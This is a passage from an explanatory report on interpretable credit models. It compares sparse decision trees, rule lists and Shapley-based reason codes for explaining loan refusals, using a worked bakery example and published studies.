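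| Tree | Cost of errors | Total at 100 per leaf | Total at 400 per leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone (1 leaf) | 8,188 | 8,288 | 8,588 |
| Ratio only (2 leaves) | 8,188 | 8,388 | 8,988 |
| Ratio, then overdrawn days (3 leaves) | 7,188 | 7,488 | 8,388 |
| The bakery's tree (4 leaves) | 6,888 | 7,288 | 8,488 |

The bakery's tree is the best of these four at a penalty of 100. Raising the penalty to 400 makes the three-leaf tree the best, and that tree has no question about years of trading. The bakery is declined under both trees, but a one-year-old café with a ratio of 1.30 gets a loan only under the smaller one. A data scientist who sets the penalty to keep the tree readable therefore also affects who gets credit.

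GOSDT saves time by solving each group of loans separately and reusing the answer when the same group appears again. It also uses proven limits to rule out splits. For example, if the total error in a group is less than the penalty for one leaf, splitting the group further cannot reduce the error enough to offset the penalty for the extra leaf.

The search was still slow on real credit data because every possible cut-off is a separate yes-or-no question, and FICO's 23 characteristics produce 1,917 of them. McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021) speed it up in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* by first training gradient-boosted trees and then trying only the cut-offs that proved useful in those trees. In one of their tests on FICO's data, this produced a seven-leaf tree in about 8 seconds, with 71.9% accuracy on applicants not in the training data.

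Even this small tree can give misleading reasons. One of its splits tests whether the applicant's last credit check was more than half a month ago. FICO's data record applicants who have had no such check as −7, and the tree treats that code as an ordinary number. Since −7 is less than 0.5, these applicants are grouped with people whom a lender checked this week. A letter that gave them "recent credit check" as a reason would match the tree's split but be false.

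### Whether a bank has to give up accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke who worked on CORELS, GOSDT and the university's FICO entry, thinks lenders should stop using complex models that need a separate explanation. In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that such an explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, the bank could use the explanation instead. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and nobody knows which applicants those are.

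This argument works well against a bank that decides with boosted trees and writes its letters from a small tree that imitates them. It is weaker against counterfactuals found by rerunning the boosted model, because those come from the model itself.

Rudin also argues that the complex model is usually unnecessary. She says that simple and complex models tend to be about equally accurate on well-prepared data in tables, and that readable models make errors in the data easier to find. Her example is a project on New York's electricity grid. Different methods differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data, but understanding the results and preparing the data again brought significant improvements.

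The FICO results support Rudin if "readable" includes points tables, since Duke's model did as well as any other. They support her less on very small models. Her 2021 slides for the Philadelphia Fed listed "sparse models", meaning very small ones, among the methods that are equally accurate on tabular data, but on FICO's data a single tree and IBM's rules were two to three points less accurate.

The Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, a summary of an article that Rudin co-wrote, says the competition required a black box with an explanation and that one team broke the rules by submitting a readable model. IBM's winning entry, a set of rules, was also readable, so at least two teams evidently saw no need for a black box.

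Skeptric's *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin*, an undated blog post, objects that readable models don't win open machine learning competitions and that most of the research cited in their favor comes from people who promote them. The second point is fair, since Rudin co-wrote most of the papers on optimal trees and rule lists discussed here, as well as Duke's comparison. IBM found a similar gap of about two points, though it also had an entry to promote.

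A larger test seems to show a far bigger loss. *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares models on 100,000 records from Lending Club, a US website for personal loans. A CART tree had a ranking score of 0.731, compared with 0.930 for LightGBM, a gradient-boosted tree model, and 0.923 for the paper's own rule-based model.

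The CART tree used default settings, which usually let a tree grow until it is far too large to read and fits past loans too closely. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about small, well-built trees. The inputs also included the amount of the borrower's last payment, which no lender can know when deciding on an application. The rule-based model did almost as well as LightGBM, but it adds up many weighted rules, too many to list in a letter.

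Nemecek and colleagues found a smaller gap when predicting which defendants would reoffend. Boosted trees were over 68% accurate and a shallow CART tree just under 67%.

Boosted trees can gain from combinations of factors. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026), which still uses FICO's data as a test, notes that such models can let the effect of heavy card use vary with the applicant's payment history and the age of the credit file. A tree with four leaves has room for only a few such combinations.

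On data like FICO's, a small tree loses about two points of accuracy and a good points table loses nothing measurable. But FICO's data came already condensed into 23 useful characteristics, including a ready-made risk score. A bank that feeds its model every transaction on a firm's account might lose more accuracy by insisting on a small tree, but these tests don't show whether it would. The main advances in small trees in 2025 and 2026 have made the search for them faster, which doesn't answer that question either.

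Even a small loss of accuracy can matter to a bank. The bakery's bank earns 8,400 on the loans its tree approves. If a boosted model caught 10 more of the 88 defaulters without refusing anyone else, the bank would save 460, raising its profit by more than 5%.

### Equally good trees that give different reasons

McTavish and colleagues print several sets of rules for FICO's data that are almost equally accurate. IBM's method, on its default settings, predicts repayment if the risk estimate is above 71 and the applicant's accounts are on average more than 47 months old. A small GOSDT tree predicts repayment if the estimate is above 70.5 when the average account age is above 59.5 months, or above 78.5 otherwise. In the same test, IBM's rules were 70.9% accurate and the tree was 70.7% accurate.

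An applicant with a risk estimate of 75 and an average account age of 50 months passes under IBM's rule but fails under the GOSDT tree. With an average age of 40 months, the applicant fails under both but would get different advice. IBM's rule requires the average age to rise by 8 months, while the GOSDT tree requires it to rise by 20 months or the risk estimate to rise to 79.

Researchers call a collection of almost equally good models a Rashomon set, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. One definition includes every tree whose total of errors and penalties is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest possible total, where ε is a small number such as 0.03. If the bakery's tree is the best one, with a total of 7,288, the limit is 7,507. The tree with three leaves qualifies, and so does this one:

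| Owner paid a card late | Second question | Past loans | Defaults | Default risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Coverage ratio below 1.40 | 650 | 72 | 11% | Decline |
| Yes | Coverage ratio of 1.40 or more | 550 | 22 | 4% | Approve |
| No | Under 2 years of trading | 260 | 26 | 10% | Decline |
| No | 2 years of trading or more | 2,540 | 58 | 2% | Approve |

This tree's errors cost 6,928, compared with 6,888 for the original. A difference of less than 1% on past loans does not reliably show which tree would do better next year.

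Suppose the bakery's owner did pay a card late. Both trees decline the loan, but a letter based on the second tree would give the late payment and the coverage ratio as the reasons and leave out the overdrawn days. Either letter would be faithful to the tree the bank used. A ratio of 1.25 would get the bakery its loan under the original tree, but the second tree requires 1.40. If some of the 14 overdrawn days belong to another company, correcting the error could reverse the original tree's decision but not the second's.

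Finding all such trees is hard because there are so many candidates. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees with four levels of questions and only 20 characteristics. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) produced the first complete lists of good trees for real datasets, and *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extended CORELS to do the same for rule lists.

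Newer programs do this for trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents one that still finds every tree in the set, so its running time grows very quickly with the number of characteristics. PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues, has a small risk of missing some trees but uses far less time and memory than earlier programs. For each possible split, it quickly builds a good tree below the split and drops the split if that tree's total is over the limit. It regularly recovers almost the whole set.

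A bank could use such a list to choose a tree that is better for applicants with almost no loss of accuracy, such as one that never counts a higher coverage ratio against an applicant, or one that uses only factors a firm can change. But it could also pick the tree whose reasons would embarrass it least. The notice rules wouldn't prevent this, because they require the bank to report accurately on the model it used, but not to disclose which others it could have used. Banks with gradient-boosted models can also choose between almost equally accurate versions, but the effects of that choice are harder to see.

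### How much of this applies to business loans

The lending tests described here all used consumer credit data, so their accuracy figures are not estimates for business loans. Records from the US Small Business Administration, which guarantees part of many bank loans to small firms, would allow a closer test because they show which loans failed. But they mostly give details of the loan, such as its size, term and industry, and lack the coverage ratios and counts of overdrawn days that a bank would use. They also leave out firms that the bank refused.

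FICO's data contain about 5,460 borrowers who had trouble repaying, roughly 30 times the 178 defaults at the bakery's bank. With so few defaults to learn from, a complex model is less likely to find subtle patterns, so a small tree might lose less accuracy in business lending than it did in the competition. Having few defaults also makes it harder to tell which of several good trees is best, so the reasons a firm receives may depend even more on which one the bank chose.

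## When a tree's rule is wrong for the firms it covers

Researchers usually compare trees by their accuracy over all applicants, but each applicant reaches only one leaf. A tree that classifies 72% of borrowers correctly overall can be 90% accurate in one leaf and 49% accurate in another. Someone refused in the second leaf is given a rule that is less accurate than a coin toss. Nemecek and colleagues looked for trees without such leaves. Their paper relies on the common misreading that US law requires decision trees, but the problem it describes arises wherever a bank uses a branch of a tree to explain a refusal. None of its data concern business loans.

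### Judging a tree by its worst leaf

The study's measure is leaf accuracy, the share of correct cases in a tree's least accurate leaf:

*A*(*T*) = min over leaves *l* of (1 / |*X*ₗ|) × Σ [*y* = *C*ₗ]

Here *X*ₗ is the set of cases in leaf *l*, *C*ₗ is the leaf's prediction, and the bracket is 1 if a case turned out as predicted and 0 otherwise. If a tree's leaves are right 90%, 80% and 55% of the time, its leaf accuracy is 55%, no matter how few cases reach the third leaf.

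In a decision tree built from data on US defendants, one leaf predicts that people under 23 with at most three prior counts will reoffend within two years. Among defendants who fit this rule, 66.8% of those used to train the tree reoffended, but only 60% of those held back for testing did. The rule was wrong for two in five of the test defendants it covered, even though the tree came from the study's own improved method.

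The most striking comparison uses a dataset called pol, which is unrelated to credit. In a tree grown by CART, one leaf was right for only 57.1% of the test cases that reached it, while every other leaf was right for at least 85.7%. The new method's tree had similar overall accuracy, and its worst leaf was right for 86.5%.

That pair makes the method look better than it did on average. Over ten splits of the same data into training and test cases, the average leaf accuracy rose only from 60.7% to 65.5%. The figures for single leaves are also unreliable, because a leaf could have as few as 50 training cases, which means about a dozen test cases. For example, 8 correct cases out of 14 would give 57.1%.

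### How the study trains such a tree

CART chooses one question at a time, so it can't aim at the worst leaf of the finished tree. Nemecek and colleagues use mixed-integer optimisation, a general technique for finding the best values of many variables at once when some of them must be whole numbers and all the constraints are linear. For a tree with four levels of questions, it works like this:

1. For each of the 15 possible questions, variables pick one characteristic and a limit.
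2. For every case and each of the 16 possible leaves, a variable is 1 if the case ends up there and 0 if not. Constraints make these variables follow the questions.
3. Each leaf has one prediction. The cases in it share a total weight of 1 equally, and only the correctly predicted cases count towards the leaf's accuracy. In a leaf with 50 cases, 40 of them correct, each case weighs 0.02 and the accuracy is 0.8.
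4. One last variable may not exceed the accuracy of any leaf in use. The program makes it as large as possible.

The weights replace division by the number of cases in a leaf, which would not be linear because that number depends on the tree.

The program starts from a CART tree and searches for up to eight hours on eight processor cores. It then merges neighbouring leaves that make the same prediction. The search didn't finish, and on average a gap of about 60% remained between the best tree found and the best result the program had not ruled out. The trees therefore improve on CART, but they haven't been proved to be the best possible.

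The study tested the method on 23 datasets, ten times each. Four of the datasets are versions of others with the non-numerical characteristics removed. Leaf accuracy was on average 7.1 percentage points higher than that of CART with the same limits on depth and leaf size, and the differences ranged from 1.4 points lower to 18.4 points higher. The experiments took about 15,500 core-hours, compared with about 500 for CART, although the new trees were already more accurate after one hour of search.

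### The credit datasets

The largest gain was on FICO's home equity data, the data from the 2018 competition. The study's appendix also has results for Taiwanese credit card customers and for a dataset called "credit", which appears to be the consumer data from the Give Me Some Credit contest. The last two columns give overall accuracy. The hybrid is the new tree with a boosted model added in each leaf.

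| Dataset | Worst leaf, CART | Worst leaf, new method | Hybrid | Boosted trees alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity | 48.8% | 67.2% | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| "Credit" | 51.5% | 64.4% | 74.6% | 77.4% |
| Taiwanese cards, all characteristics | 44.7% | 52.5% | 71.2% | 71.8% |
| Taiwanese cards, numbers only | 50.1% | 51.4% | 71.2% | 71.6% |

With two possible outcomes, a leaf that is right less than half the time would do better if it predicted the opposite. CART's worst leaf was this inaccurate on FICO's data and on one version of the Taiwanese data. On FICO's data, the new method fixed this without lowering the hybrid's accuracy. On the Taiwanese data, the new method's worst leaf was still right only about half the time, and on "credit" the hybrid lost 2.8 points of accuracy, the largest loss in the study.

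### A boosted model in every leaf

The small trees are less accurate overall than boosted trees, so Nemecek and colleagues add a second stage. The small tree sorts cases into leaves, and a separate boosted model in each leaf makes the final decision. Averaged over the datasets, this hybrid comes within about one point of XGBoost.

The small tree's own prediction matches the final decision in only 62.3% of cases. Suppose 1,000 firms apply to a bank that uses such a hybrid and refuses half of them. At that rate, the tree and the boosted models would give different results for 377 firms. If those differences split evenly between approvals and refusals, the bank would refuse about 190 firms whose branch ends in an approval. The bank can't give those firms that branch as the reason for refusing them.

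The study treats the tree's explanation as valid whenever the two stages agree, which is too generous for a notice to an applicant. The boosted model in the bakery's leaf might decline the loan mainly because of the owner's credit record. If the tree would also have declined it, this counts as agreement, but a letter citing only the coverage ratio and the overdrawn days would leave out the main reason. Those two facts did determine which boosted model assessed the bakery, but US rules don't allow a lender to omit a principal reason. The 62.3% is therefore an upper limit on how often the branch could be the full explanation. For hybrids built on CART trees, the limit is only slightly higher, at 63.5%.

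Another kind of hybrid avoids this problem for the cases its readable part handles. In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) let a readable model replace the complex one wherever the complex one adds little. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) defines the transparency of such a system as the share of cases that go to the readable part. If 62.3% were the transparency in this sense, the bank could send that share of its applicants a rule that actually decided their case.

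Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) extend the idea with "multistage defer trees", a chain of small trees. Each tree decides most of the cases it receives and passes the rest to the next tree or, at the end of the chain, to a complex model. They report that such chains can match large collections of trees, while most cases go through only one or a few small trees. Firms whose cases reach the complex model would still need some other explanation, and they may well be the borderline applicants, who have the most use for one.

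*Improving the Usefulness of Decision Trees as Explanations* (Němeček, Pevný and Marecek, 2026) appears to be a later version of their study. Its title no longer contains the word "validity". "Usefulness" suits lending better, because a bank can have good grounds to apply a rule that is wrong for most of the firms it covers.

### What a decline rule means when few firms default

If we read the rule in the bakery's leaf as a prediction that such firms default, it is wrong for 88% of the past borrowers in that leaf. The rule in the other declining leaf is wrong for 90%, so the whole tree has a leaf accuracy of 10% on this reading.

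The study's credit figures look far better because its data are artificial in one respect. They come from a benchmark by Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, who kept equal numbers of cases with each outcome. Treating the bakery bank's 4,000 loans in the same way would mean giving the 178 defaults as much total weight as the 3,822 repaid loans:

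| Leaf | Share that defaulted | Share after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio below 1.25, more than 10 overdrawn days | 12% | 75% |
| Ratio below 1.25, 10 overdrawn days or fewer | 5% | 53% |
| Ratio of 1.25 or more, under 2 years of trading | 10% | 70% |
| Ratio of 1.25 or more, 2 years of trading or more | 2% | 30% |

The rule is right for 12% of the real borrowers it covers, but in the balanced data it seems right for 75%. Balancing also makes defaults the majority in the second leaf, so a program trained on such data would decline firms that the bank approves. In effect, balancing lowers the cut-off from a default rate of 8% to the bank's average of 4.45%.

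The same correction works in reverse. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) gives the real default rate in the Give Me Some Credit data as 6.7%. If "credit" is a balanced version of those data, a leaf that declines applicants and is right 64.4% of the time there corresponds to a default rate of between 11% and 12% among actual borrowers, about the same as in the bakery's leaf.

Maximising leaf accuracy on the bank's real loans would fail for the same reason as minimising plain errors. The merging step would reduce the tree to a single leaf that approves everyone, with a leaf accuracy of 95.6%.

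A lender can instead test the weaker claim that more than 8% of the firms in a declining leaf default. The evidence for this is strong in the bakery's leaf, which had 60 defaults among 500 loans. If the true risk were exactly 8%, 60 or more defaults would occur less than one time in 500. The evidence is much weaker in the leaf for young firms, which had 30 defaults among 300 loans. With a true risk of 8%, 30 or more defaults would occur about one time in eight. Even this overstates the evidence, because the program chose the two-year limit using these same loans.

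So the bank could judge its tree by the leaf whose default rate is closest to the cut-off. Here that is the leaf for young firms, whose rate is only 2 points above the cut-off. This measure still focuses on the worst-served applicants, and the bank can calculate it from the table it already has.

### A refusal for having too much cash

The tree's other fault is that it can decline a young firm for having a better coverage ratio. The bank declines a florist with 1 year of trading, 5 overdrawn days and a ratio of 1.40, but would approve it if the ratio were 1.20. In principle, the florist could get the loan by paying out cash to its owner before applying again.

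A model is monotonic in a characteristic if raising that characteristic, with everything else equal, never moves the score in the wrong direction. *Talking Trees* (2025) defines this formally and gives the example that default risk should rise with a client's debt burden. The paper also describes a simple check, which is to vary one characteristic across its range for each case and see whether the prediction ever moves the wrong way. The bakery's tree fails this check for every firm with under 2 years of trading and at most 10 overdrawn days.

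Young firms with worse ratios may in fact default more often, as one would expect. Suppose that 45 of the 800 past borrowers in the 5% leaf were young firms and that 5 of those 45 defaulted. Their default rate was then 11%, slightly above the 10% for young firms with better ratios. The tree doesn't split that branch by age, so the florist with a ratio of 1.20 benefits from the good record of older firms.

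The question is missing because the bank wanted a readable tree. Declining those 45 firms would have avoided 5 defaults at 46 each and lost 40 good loans at 4 each, a net saving of 70. This is less than the penalty of 100 for each added leaf, so the program leaves the question out.

The bank can repair the tree in two ways:

- **Add the question about age to the second branch.** The total of errors and penalties rises from 7,288 to 7,318, and the bank declines the florist at both ratios.
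- **Remove the question about age altogether.** The total rises to 7,488, and the bank approves the florist at both ratios.

Either tree would be within the 3% limit used earlier to define equally good trees. Both are monotonic, so the rule alone doesn't determine whether the florist should get a loan.

For larger models, programs such as XGBoost can enforce monotonic constraints during training. Koklev trained boosted models with and without these constraints on five datasets to measure how much performance they lose. On the two largest datasets, both consumer data, the constraints lowered ranking scores by 0.1% to 0.2%. Performance fell most on the only company data, a set of Polish firms of which 4.7% went bankrupt. The ranking score there fell by 2.4% on average, and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted risks, got 12.9% worse.

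That is a warning for business lending, but only a rough estimate. The Polish data cover bankruptcies rather than unpaid loans, and Koklev constrained 41 of the 64 financial ratios with only about 7,400 firms in the data used for training. The test set was also small, and XGBoost's loss in ranking score was likely between 0.1% and 4.4%. A bank that constrains only a few well-understood figures might see a much smaller drop.

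*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), a paper from the US bank Wells Fargo, argues that all credit models should meet such constraints where the expected direction is known, because a model that breaks them won't produce reasonable explanations of refusals. The florist's case supports this, since "We would have approved your loan if your coverage ratio had been below 1.25" accurately describes the tree's decision but is not an explanation any bank would want to send.

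### Conditions that don't belong in the letter

The florist's branch has two conditions, a coverage ratio of 1.25 or more and less than 2 years of trading. A bank that copies the branch into its letter lists a healthy coverage ratio among the reasons for refusal.

Branches can also contain conditions that make no difference to the decision. Suppose the bank redraws its tree to ask first about years of trading, then the coverage ratio, then overdrawn days where they matter. The new tree has six leaves instead of four but makes the same decision for every possible firm. The bakery's branch now requires at least 2 years of trading, a ratio below 1.25 and more than 10 overdrawn days. The first condition is irrelevant because the bank declines any firm that meets the other two, however long it has traded. It also counts in the bakery's favour, so the owner would be puzzled to find it in the letter.

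McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, show that such redrawn trees can make identical decisions but differ in how important each characteristic appears. They propose writing the tree as a logical formula that is the same for all versions. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) identifies problems with both the speed and the correctness of their method and offers faster algorithms. When a bank gets different reasons from equally good trees, some of those differences therefore reflect only the order of the questions.

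The remedy is to find a sufficient reason, which computer scientists call an abductive explanation. *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees* (Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a minimal part of the applicant's data that is enough to lead to the same decision. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) finds one by removing conditions from the branch one at a time. After each removal, a program checks whether any firm that meets the remaining conditions could reach a leaf with a different decision. If so, it puts the condition back.

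In the bakery's redrawn branch, removing the condition on age would not lead to any approvals, so that condition stays out. Without the condition on the ratio, a firm with 2 years of trading and a ratio of 1.30 would be approved, so that condition goes back in. The condition on overdrawn days also goes back in, because removing it would allow an approval too. The two remaining conditions are the same two reasons as in the original tree.

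Izza and colleagues found that unnecessary conditions are common in decision trees. In trees with at most six levels, built by a commercial program that aims at readability, 32% of branches had at least one. The figure was 73% for a dataset called "lending" and 38% for a well-known set of German consumer loans. In the affected branches, a quarter or slightly more of the characteristics were unnecessary on average. Published trees from programs that search for the best small tree had unnecessary conditions in 55% to 75% of their branches, and one branch with five characteristics needed only two. Removing the unnecessary conditions from a whole tree built by the commercial program took 0.06 seconds on average, so computing time is not a good reason to leave them in.

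A firm can have more than one sufficient reason for refusal. A one-year-old bakery with a ratio of 1.10 and 14 overdrawn days, for example, has two. The low ratio and the overdrawn days are together enough for a refusal, and so are the overdrawn days and the short trading history, because with those two the bank declines at any ratio. A program that stops at the first reason it finds would leave out either the ratio or the age, though a US lender would be safer naming all three factors. Because the overdrawn days appear in both reasons, reducing them to 10 would be enough to win the loan, while changing only the ratio or only the age would not.

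Shortening the branch can't remove the florist's good ratio from the reason, because the tree approves some young firms with worse ratios. If a tree is monotonic in the ratio and declines every young firm with a ratio of 1.25 or more, it must also decline those with lower ratios. The condition on the ratio then makes no difference, and the bank can delete it. A bank that wants to keep favourable facts out of its reasons therefore needs both a monotonic tree and shortened branches.

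### The hidden conditions in a rule list

Rule lists seem to avoid long branches because the bank can quote the single rule that decided the case, but that rule applies only if all the earlier conditions were false. *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) notes this, though it also describes rule lists as completely transparent and says that people can interpret the conditions as reasons.

A bank that quotes only the third rule of the bakery's list to the florist seems to be stating a general policy against young firms. The full reason for the refusal is that neither of the first two rules applied and the florist had traded for under 2 years. This simplifies to the same two conditions as in the tree, including the favourable one about the ratio.

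A firm reaches a later rule in a list only if no earlier rule applied to it, and the number of ways this can happen grows quickly. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (2023) points out that the opposite of several conditions joined by "and" is a series of their opposites joined by "or". The first rule requires a ratio below 1.25 and more than 10 overdrawn days, so a firm escapes it if its ratio is at least 1.25 or it has 10 or fewer overdrawn days. If nine such rules with two conditions each come before the tenth, a firm can reach the tenth in up to 2⁹ = 512 ways. A branch in a tree with four levels has at most four conditions.

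The final "otherwise" causes the most trouble when it leads to a refusal, as it did in IBM's entry in the FICO competition. No rule describes the applicants that entry would decline, so the lender has to work out which conditions they failed.

Sufficient reasons help here too. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) gives an example in which a rule with four conditions is reduced to two conditions. But *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that finding such reasons is computationally hard for rule lists, whereas for trees the time needed grows only moderately with the tree's size. A bank can find them by hand for a list of four rules, but it might prefer to use a tree if the list would have forty.

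### How far a limit on depth helps

The simplest way to shorten explanations is to allow fewer questions. Nemecek and colleagues chose a tree with four levels partly because it fits on a sheet of A4 paper. They cite psychological research suggesting that people can understand logical rules with up to 5 to 9 conditions, depending on ability.

In an early test, CART trees with at most four levels also had leaf accuracies 21 to 24 points higher than those with up to 20 levels. Much of that gain may have come from larger leaves, since the test didn't fix a minimum number of cases per leaf. The new method did worse with a fifth level, probably because the search was too large to make good progress in eight hours.

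A depth limit caps the length of a branch but doesn't guarantee that every condition in it matters. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) acknowledges that this is true of its method, which limits the number of steps, and does not claim that the resulting explanations are minimal.

Using fewer questions in a tree can also create the florist's problem. The repaired tree that declines the florist at both ratios needs a third level. A bank that limits its trees to two levels would have to remove the question about age or keep refusing young firms for having better coverage ratios.

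## The Wells Fargo method for drawing reasons from a complex model

A bank that finds small decision trees too limiting can keep a complex model, such as gradient-boosted trees, and calculate the reasons for each refusal afterwards. One way to do this is feature attribution, which assigns a share of the score to each of the applicant's characteristics. In 2022, six researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, set out one such method in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The measurements reported here come from consumer credit or simulated data, so they are only a rough guide to business loans.

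### From a score to a list of reasons

The method has four steps:

1. The bank groups related characteristics into factors that make sense as reasons. For example, several measures of late payment become one factor.
2. As the reference profile, it chooses a real or constructed applicant that it would approve.
3. It divides the difference between the refused applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors.
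4. It gives the applicant the factors with the largest shares as its reasons.

The third step uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of default. The odds are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. The bakery's 12% risk gives odds of 12 to 88 and log-odds of −1.99. A 2% risk gives log-odds of −3.89.

Dividing the difference is easy if the model is a points table, because each factor has its own points. It is harder when the effect of one factor depends on another. In the bakery's tree, overdrawn days matter only if the coverage ratio is below 1.25, so it isn't obvious how much of the high score comes from each factor.

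In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the similar problem of how players could divide something they won together. To apply his rule to a loan, the bank starts from the reference profile, changes the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each change raises the score. These amounts depend on the order of the changes, so the bank goes through every possible order. A factor's Shapley value is the average of its amounts across all orders.

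The bakery's tree doesn't need this method, but it makes a convenient test because anyone can look up its scores. Take as the reference a firm with a coverage ratio of 1.30, 5 overdrawn days and 3 years of trading, which has a 2% risk. The bakery also has 3 years of trading, so only two factors differ:

| Order of changes | Rise from coverage ratio | Rise from overdrawn days |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio first (2% to 5% to 12%) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
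| Overdrawn days first (2% to 2% to 12%) | 1.90 | 0 |
| Average | 1.42 | 0.48 |

The two averages add up to 1.90, the whole difference. The coverage ratio accounts for 75% of it and the overdrawn days for 25%, so a letter with two reasons would contain the same two facts as the tree's branch.

With *m* factors, the share of factor *k* is

Σ over *S* of |*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*! × [*f*(*S* and *k*) − *f*(*S*)]

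Here *S* runs over all sets of the other factors, and *f*(*S*) is the log-odds of a mixed profile with the applicant's values for the factors in *S* and the reference's values for the rest. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *k*. Shapley proved that only this rule has a certain set of attractive properties, including that the shares add up to the whole difference and that a factor that never affects the score gets nothing.

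A model with *m* factors requires scoring 2*ᵐ* mixed profiles, which is 1,024 for ten factors and about a million for twenty. The Wells Fargo researchers consider twenty manageable, but a model with hundreds of separate characteristics requires grouping them or taking a shortcut. SHAP, a popular family of programs for calculating Shapley values, uses such shortcuts. It usually compares the applicant with an average over many records instead of one approved profile.

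Grouping also keeps the mixed profiles realistic. If the bank changed a firm's overdraft balance but not its overdraft limit, the resulting profile might have an overdraft far larger than any bank would allow. The model was not trained on such profiles, so its score would mean little.

The researchers demonstrated the method on simulated credit card data for 50,000 customers. One refused applicant had a predicted risk of 86%. When the ten characteristics were treated separately, three measures of late payment accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of the difference, and the length of the credit history accounted for 27%. A letter with four reasons would therefore have described late payments three times. After grouping, late payments counted as one reason, which accounted for 76% of the difference.

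### The choice of reference profile

Another applicant in the same demonstration narrowly failed, with a risk of 29% against a cut-off of 25%. The method compared this applicant with a reference that had the 75th-percentile value of each characteristic and a risk of only 1.6%. On the log-odds scale, the applicant was 0.22 above the cut-off but 3.24 above the reference. About 93% of the difference that the method divided was therefore the gap between a barely acceptable applicant and a very safe one.

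The method works with any approved reference. The Wells Fargo researchers also mention medians, the approved profile nearest to the applicant, and the nearest one the applicant could reach by changing only certain characteristics. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cut-off. They write that a refusal letter should explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving them, and should help the applicant to qualify. One of the two methods in the US commentary also compares refused applicants with those who narrowly passed.

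A closer reference can reverse the ranking of the bakery's reasons. One such reference is an approved firm with a ratio of 1.20, 8 overdrawn days, 3 years of trading and a 5% risk. The bakery's ratio of 1.10 and the firm's 1.20 are both below the tree's limit of 1.25, so the difference between them doesn't affect the score. The method therefore attributes the whole difference in risk to the overdrawn days and none to the coverage ratio. The owner learns that reducing the overdrawn days would win the loan, but not that raising the ratio to 1.25 would also win it.

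Even near the cut-off, many different applicants could serve as the reference. In October 2026 Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice among them matters. (Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper.) They trained boosted trees on simulated credit records, set the cut-off to refuse the riskiest 20%, and took 400 refused applicants in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 who had just passed, first picking the 50 at random and then picking the most similar ones.

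The leading reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants. Errors in the model had much less effect. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data and kept the same comparison group, the leading reason changed for only 7%.

The paper describes one applicant in detail, chosen because the change was unusually large. This person had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of their credit limit.

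| | Random group | Similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Had a late account | 54% | 100% |
| Average use of credit limit | 53% | 27% |
| Share due to late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Share due to use of credit lines | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Share due to length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Compared with a random group, the applicant stood out for late payments. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, so the applicant's heavy use of credit stood out instead. Both columns divide the difference exactly, and Shapley's rule gives no basis for choosing between them. Using the random group seems closer to the US commentary, which doesn't mention matching applicants by similarity. A bank could also calculate both and send whichever reasons it preferred, unless it had committed to one group beforehand.

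The random group would also produce a strange second reason. The length of the applicant's credit history counted against them, even though their oldest account was more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov had built the simulation so that new borrowers with heavy credit use were less risky than established ones. The florist had a similar problem when the tree refused it for a high coverage ratio. An attribution method will report such a reason accurately even if it doesn't make sense.

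### Factors that matter only in combination

Shanklin and colleagues raise a different doubt with an example. In it, a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
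| Short credit history | 4 | 2 |
| Heavy card use | 4 | 2 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit checks | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The short history gets the full 4 in the half of all orders where it comes after card use, and nothing in the other half, so its average is 2. Card use also averages 2, for the same reason. A letter with two reasons therefore names late payments and credit checks, although improving the history or the card use would help more than improving either of those. A fall of 4 divides the odds of default by about 55, and a fall of 3 divides them by about 20. If the figure for card use were a mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

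There is still a case for the Shapley shares. The falls in the middle column add up to 13.5 instead of the actual difference of 9.5 because that column counts the joint effect twice. An applicant who could fix both named problems would also gain 5.5, more than from correcting the history and the card use together.

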